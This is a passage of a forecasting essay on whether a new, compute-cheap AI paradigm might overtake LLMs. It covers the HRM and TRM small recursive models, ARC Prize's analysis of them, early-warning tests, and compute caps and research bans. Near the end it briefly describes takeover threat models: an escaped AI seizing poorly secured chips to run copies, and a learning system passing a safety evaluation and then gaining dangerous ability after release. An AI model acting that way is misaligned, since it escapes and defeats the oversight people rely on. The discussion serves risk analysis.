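Byrnes says he finds it tricky to turn his view into predictions about what LLMs will and won't do. He is confident that they could never wipe out humanity and then go on to advance science by centuries and colonise the galaxy. He thinks they probably couldn't wipe out humanity even if they didn't survive afterwards, but he is less sure of this. His position is hard to test, because LLMs could take over most jobs without contradicting it.

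### If AGI needs a new paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that AGI need not be far off even if Byrnes is right that LLMs will stall. He starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the typical wait for an equally important advance would be another nine years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which was 16 years old, it would be another 16.

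In the law's simplest form, something that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a + t) of lasting at least t more. It therefore has a 25 percent chance of ending within a/3 years. That period is three years for an advance as important as the transformer and about five for one as important as deep learning, which matches Alexander's figures. He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI forecast similar dates.

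The result depends on how deep a change AGI requires. Alexander lists the multi-layer neural network of 1967 as an earlier landmark. If AGI needed an advance that basic, the same formula would give a 25 percent chance of one within about 20 years. The law also predicts only that some comparable advance will come, and that advance might not lead to AGI. Ideas may also get harder to find, but Alexander notes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate.

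He also expects companies to put a new paradigm to use quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. While LLMs keep improving, companies have little reason to risk anything else. If LLMs stopped improving, he thinks a few months of confusion would follow while companies tried the alternatives they already had. Progress would then continue from where LLMs had stopped, at the same rate.

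Alexander's forecast is nearly the opposite of the brain-in-a-box scenario, although both include a new paradigm. Alexander expects the large companies to adopt it and the trend to continue, while Byrnes expects it to need so little compute that the trend no longer applies. Alexander's only reason for expecting progress to continue at the old rate under a new learning algorithm is that earlier paradigms let scaling continue. His point about incentives also supports Byrnes's scenario, because if the leading companies neglect alternatives while LLMs are doing well, a small team has more time to find one first.

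### Whether LLMs would find the next paradigm

LLMs might also make the discovery themselves. Byrnes replies that LLMs will help with the research only in the way other useful software has, and that he isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery. Most AI safety researchers already work on the dangers of LLMs, which he regards as the lesser problem, and he wants to discuss what happens after the paradigm changes.

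The first reply has become harder to defend. LLMs have solved famous open problems, which a tool like PyTorch doesn't do, and Anthropic's models already seem to speed up LLM research considerably. The second reply is reasonable if the only question is how dangerous the new AI would be. It is a weaker defense of the forecast that a small team will surprise an unprepared world, because a world in which LLMs can invent new learning algorithms would already be very different.

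Mathematical research also differs from the search for an algorithm in ways that favour Byrnes. In mathematics, somebody has already stated the problem, and a computer can check the proof. Choosing a research direction is more a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that once people knew Astra had found a proof in algebra, two other models also found one in an ordinary chat window. He concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question.

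That could help a small team. A few researchers with the right question about how brains learn could rent an LLM to work on it for very little money. But the large companies have stronger unreleased models and, by one estimate Mowshowitz quotes, apply something like 10,000 times as much compute to them as the public can. The companies could try many more questions, so LLMs probably help them more.

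### How 2026 changes the odds

Some well-informed people changed their minds during 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Fast progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Tom Davidson, who helped develop Forethought's model of AI research, also changed his view after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion to follow.

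The forecasting record also gives some reason to distrust claims that AI will stall. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent. But he recalls that in 2022 a group of proven forecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, a result it achieved in July 2025.

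These developments make the scenario less likely mainly by leaving less time for a new paradigm to arrive before LLMs automate human work. Byrnes expects takeoff to begin between about 2030 and 2050. Assuming each year in that period is equally likely, the new paradigm has an even chance of coming first if LLMs fully automate human work in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, and almost no chance if Patel is right about 2030.

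The year's results are weaker evidence on whether LLMs will stall at all, because Byrnes expected LLMs to be best at this kind of work. Suppose, as a guess, that the results were three times as likely if LLMs can reach superintelligence as if they can't. Someone who put the chance of a stall at 50 percent should then lower it to 25 percent, and someone who put it at 90 percent should lower it to 75 percent.

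The results of 2026 have almost no bearing on whether a much better learning algorithm exists, how little compute it would need, or how quickly it would pass human level once it worked. All three parts of the scenario could be true even if LLMs reach superintelligence first. In that case, an LLM in a large company's data centre would be the most likely to discover the algorithm.

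## What warning a breakthrough would give, and what regulation could do

Anyone can follow the progress of LLMs through public releases and tests such as METR's. A different kind of AI could develop with few forecasters watching, and Byrnes expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years. To notice it in time, a forecaster would have to know who is looking for a successor to LLMs and which of their results to take seriously.

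### Who is looking for a successor

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings will change. He considers LLMs a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That would pay for more than 75,000 training runs of the size Byrnes expects, at the earlier estimate of $13,000 each. If the algorithm is as cheap to train as Byrnes thinks, AMI already has enough money and would need only to discover it.

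LeCun and colleagues have published LeWorldModel, a world model with only about 15 million parameters. It predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel, and French Tech Journal reports that it plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large general-purpose models. The result is useful in a narrow area, but the model is far from being able to start a company.

Other well-known researchers have made similar moves. Fei-Fei Li co-founded World Labs in 2024 and calls spatial intelligence "the next frontier of AI", according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, have also started companies.

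Outsiders may learn little about these companies' progress. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* notes that AMI publishes research. But ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises September remarks by an AMI vice-president, who described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. Fundraising is easier to see, but it mostly shows where investors expect a breakthrough, and a team that needs only ten chips may never have to raise money.

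Neuroscience could also supply the missing design. The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, completed in 2025, shows which cells connect to which, but a wiring diagram alone doesn't reveal the rule by which connections change. A simulation of the cortex that learned something useful would be a much stronger sign of a coming breakthrough than a larger map.

### The small recursive models of 2025

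In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small Singapore company, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired network with 27 million parameters that beat several LLMs at a test of reasoning. This looked a lot like the start of Byrnes's scenario.

The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Sapient reported 41 percent for HRM, which had trained on about 1,000 puzzles and no text.

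HRM has two small networks. One updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while the other updates quickly and handles details. After each round of computation, an outer loop feeds the result back in for refinement, until a learned signal stops it. Sapient credited the two-speed design, which it modelled on the brain.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC contest, checked this. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model, then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced it.

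- **The brain-inspired design** added little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points, without any tuning.
- **The outer loop** mattered much more. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- **Training on the test puzzles' own examples** supplied most of the performance. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent.

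When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the puzzle's examples. During training, it has to learn which rule belongs to which number. This wasn't cheating, because the answers to the test grids stayed hidden. But HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose number it has never seen, whereas a person can look at the examples.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It dropped the biological arguments and replaced HRM's two networks with a single one of 7 million parameters. Though less brain-like, TRM did better than HRM on every test reported in the paper, including difficult sudokus, where accuracy rose from 55 to 87 percent.

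But TRM has the same weakness. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public copy that scored 40 percent by voting across its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, and 29 percent with a single try. It scored zero when the identification numbers were replaced with blank or random ones.

The table shows how these models compared with others by the end of 2025. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

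| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, reported by its developers | 41% | 5% |
| HRM, verified by ARC Prize | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, reported by its developer | 45% | 8% |
| TRM, adapted within the contest's compute limits | – | 6.67% |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | – | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, an LLM | – | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, an LLM, with an added refinement loop | – | 54% |

The adapted version comes from *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), and the last three scores from ARC Prize (2025). TRM's 8 percent beat the 4.9 percent of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but newer LLMs scored far higher within two months. The contest winner combined parts based on TRM with a different kind of model. Greenblatt expects developers to use the early versions of any new paradigm in this way.

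### What followed

If HRM had been the first version of Byrnes's algorithm, it should have improved enormously by now. Most of the later work has instead made small models better at puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) simplified TRM again and gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but only half a point on ARC-AGI-2. Some other successors solve over 98 percent of the hard sudokus. But *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one unknown cell. HRM's design assumes that its repeated steps will settle on a stable answer, and the paper attributes the failure to their not doing so.

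Sapient has also moved beyond puzzles. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model for $1,472. Training took 46 hours on 16 H100s and used about 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of what Byrnes expects an AGI to need. The model was competitive with open models two to seven times its size, whose developers had used 96 to 432 times as much compute. Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced that the model needed a thousandth of the training text that leading models require.

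Much of the improvement came from changes that have nothing to do with the brain. Wang and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, scored the model only on the answers, and let it read each question as a whole. On a broad test of academic subjects, these changes raised an ordinary transformer from 40.6 to 53.2 percent. Switching to HRM's design then raised the score to 60.7. With ordinary training, the same switch added only about 3 points.

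The saving also excludes the cost of making the training material. That material included machine-written answers and the output of reasoning models with the reasoning removed, so HRM-Text relies on compute that others used, much as a distilled model does. Its 40 billion tokens of text are also about 300 times what a 12-year-old has heard. HRM-Text shows that a small company can run serious experiments cheaply, but not that the company has found a human-like way of learning. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the design above a billion parameters.

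### What to ask of the next such result

HRM's dependence on identification numbers was a better guide to its importance than its high score, which drew far more attention. It would be useful to run the same check on any new system, by testing whether it can learn a kind of task that nobody prepared it for, without engineers retraining it. ARC Prize designed its next test, ARC-AGI-3, partly for this purpose. The test uses unfamiliar games in which the player has to explore and discover the goal, and it compares how many actions people and AIs need. A high score from a small system that had never practised on similar games would be much more worrying than HRM's.

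A forecaster should also ask whether the result holds on tasks its developers didn't choose, and what happens when somebody replaces the new part with a standard one of the same size. That replacement test showed most of what was misleading about HRM. The test is worth repeating with several amounts of training compute, because the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, and another method's advantage might shrink.

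It also matters whether the system can do anything LLMs can't. Test scores are a poor guide to this, since LLMs overtook TRM so quickly. A better sign would be a system that kept improving at an unfamiliar job over weeks of use, from about as much experience as a person needs. Even if it were less skilled than an LLM, it would have the kind of lasting learning that Byrnes thinks LLMs lack. The experiment described earlier, in which a new learner reaches a three-year-old's understanding from nothing, would be stronger evidence.

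Outsiders could not run these checks if a team kept its method secret. ARC Prize took about two months to work out what was behind HRM's score, and could do so because Sapient had released the code.

### How much warning Byrnes expects

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the method to remain niche until very shortly before superintelligence, even if it has a few profitable uses in robotics. If it does little until its essential parts are in place, there may be no partial success to notice, so a lack of alarming results is only weak evidence of safety. In Greenblatt's view, there could be more warning because large companies would already be using expensive early versions.

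If Byrnes is right that developers won't release the new AI before superintelligence arrives, forecasters will also have no sales figures or public test scores to go by. The developers might not even use the new AI much themselves.

Testing before release would also be less reliable than it is for LLMs, because a system that goes on learning might later figure out something it failed to understand during a test. For example, it might be unable to design a weapon when evaluated but learn how to after release.

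If other groups learned how the method worked, they could copy it and make the takeoff even faster, but if the developers kept it secret, outside researchers couldn't assess the danger or work on making this kind of AI safe. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to do that safety work while the paradigm still looks irrelevant, and thinks they can start from the study of brains.

### Limits on computing power

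Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre is and what it is running would help governments only a little.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether the cap would work depends on which estimate of the first version's compute needs is right.

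| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 10²¹ | 1/1,000 |
| AGI, by Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² | 1/50 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| Early version of a new paradigm, in Greenblatt's example | 3 × 10²⁶ | 300 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

A cap at this level would stop Greenblatt's early version but not Byrnes's AGI. To stop Byrnes's AGI, governments would have to limit runs that ten H100s can finish in two months, and Byrnes thinks a cluster that small is almost impossible to track.

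Even in Greenblatt's case, the protection would weaken as algorithms improved. His early version would need a 300-fold improvement to fit under the cap, which would take about five years if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as the proposal assumes. Forethought thinks the cap would last longer. At its estimated 13-month doubling time for a small, fixed amount of compute, the same improvement would take nearly nine years. This is a good argument for caps if AGI comes from LLMs or something similar, but a new paradigm might improve at a very different rate.

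A cap could also push developers toward the kind of methods Byrnes thinks are dangerous. One explanation for the dependence on scale, discussed earlier, is that developers looked for methods that make good use of ever more compute. If the law stopped their training runs from growing, many would look instead for methods that get more out of small runs.

Controlling large data centres might still help after somebody had trained an AGI. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, and says an AI could gain power by seizing poorly secured ones. Better security could limit how many copies an escaped AI ran at first. Byrnes doesn't expect that to be enough, because he sees no way to keep a superintelligence from being able to overpower everyone else.

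### Limits on research

The proposal for a 10²⁴ cap would also ban some research on algorithms. It describes such a ban as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but necessary because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the cap. Forethought replies that if progress depends on scale, a cap reduces the need for a ban.

Another plan, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this can work, because larger runs make good ideas easier to spot. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a poorly implemented one would now beat older networks by perhaps a factor of 100, and somebody would soon notice.

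A ban on research would at least target the people Byrnes worries about. He thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. But he considers such a ban so unlikely to become law that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea. He cites as a precedent an American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm. The restriction failed to stop the algorithm spreading, and the courts struck it down as unconstitutional. An inspector would also have trouble telling a dangerous paper on small models from thousands of harmless ones.

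Byrnes thinks that requiring developers to publish their code would make things worse by speeding up the takeoff, and that a small group could ignore the rule. Voluntary secrecy is a better option, though he thinks it would gain a leading group months at best. Greenblatt suggests that Byrnes may be leaving out some arguments for fear of helping someone build this kind of AI.

Byrnes is also wary of campaigns against LLMs. Researchers who want to replace LLMs can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too, and he says almost all of those doing the most dangerous work already describe it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade regulators as well as themselves. He gives examples of this language but no case where it changed a policy, so it's hard to say how much harm the campaigns do. He also concedes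 a point the campaigners would likely make, that people warned about AGI in general terms for decades and hardly anyone listened until there were LLMs to point to.

The measures he does support are modest. Governments could announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and changes to liability law might help. He thinks educating the public about the dangers of AI beyond LLMs would delay AGI only slightly, but would still be worthwhile because it also strengthens safety research.
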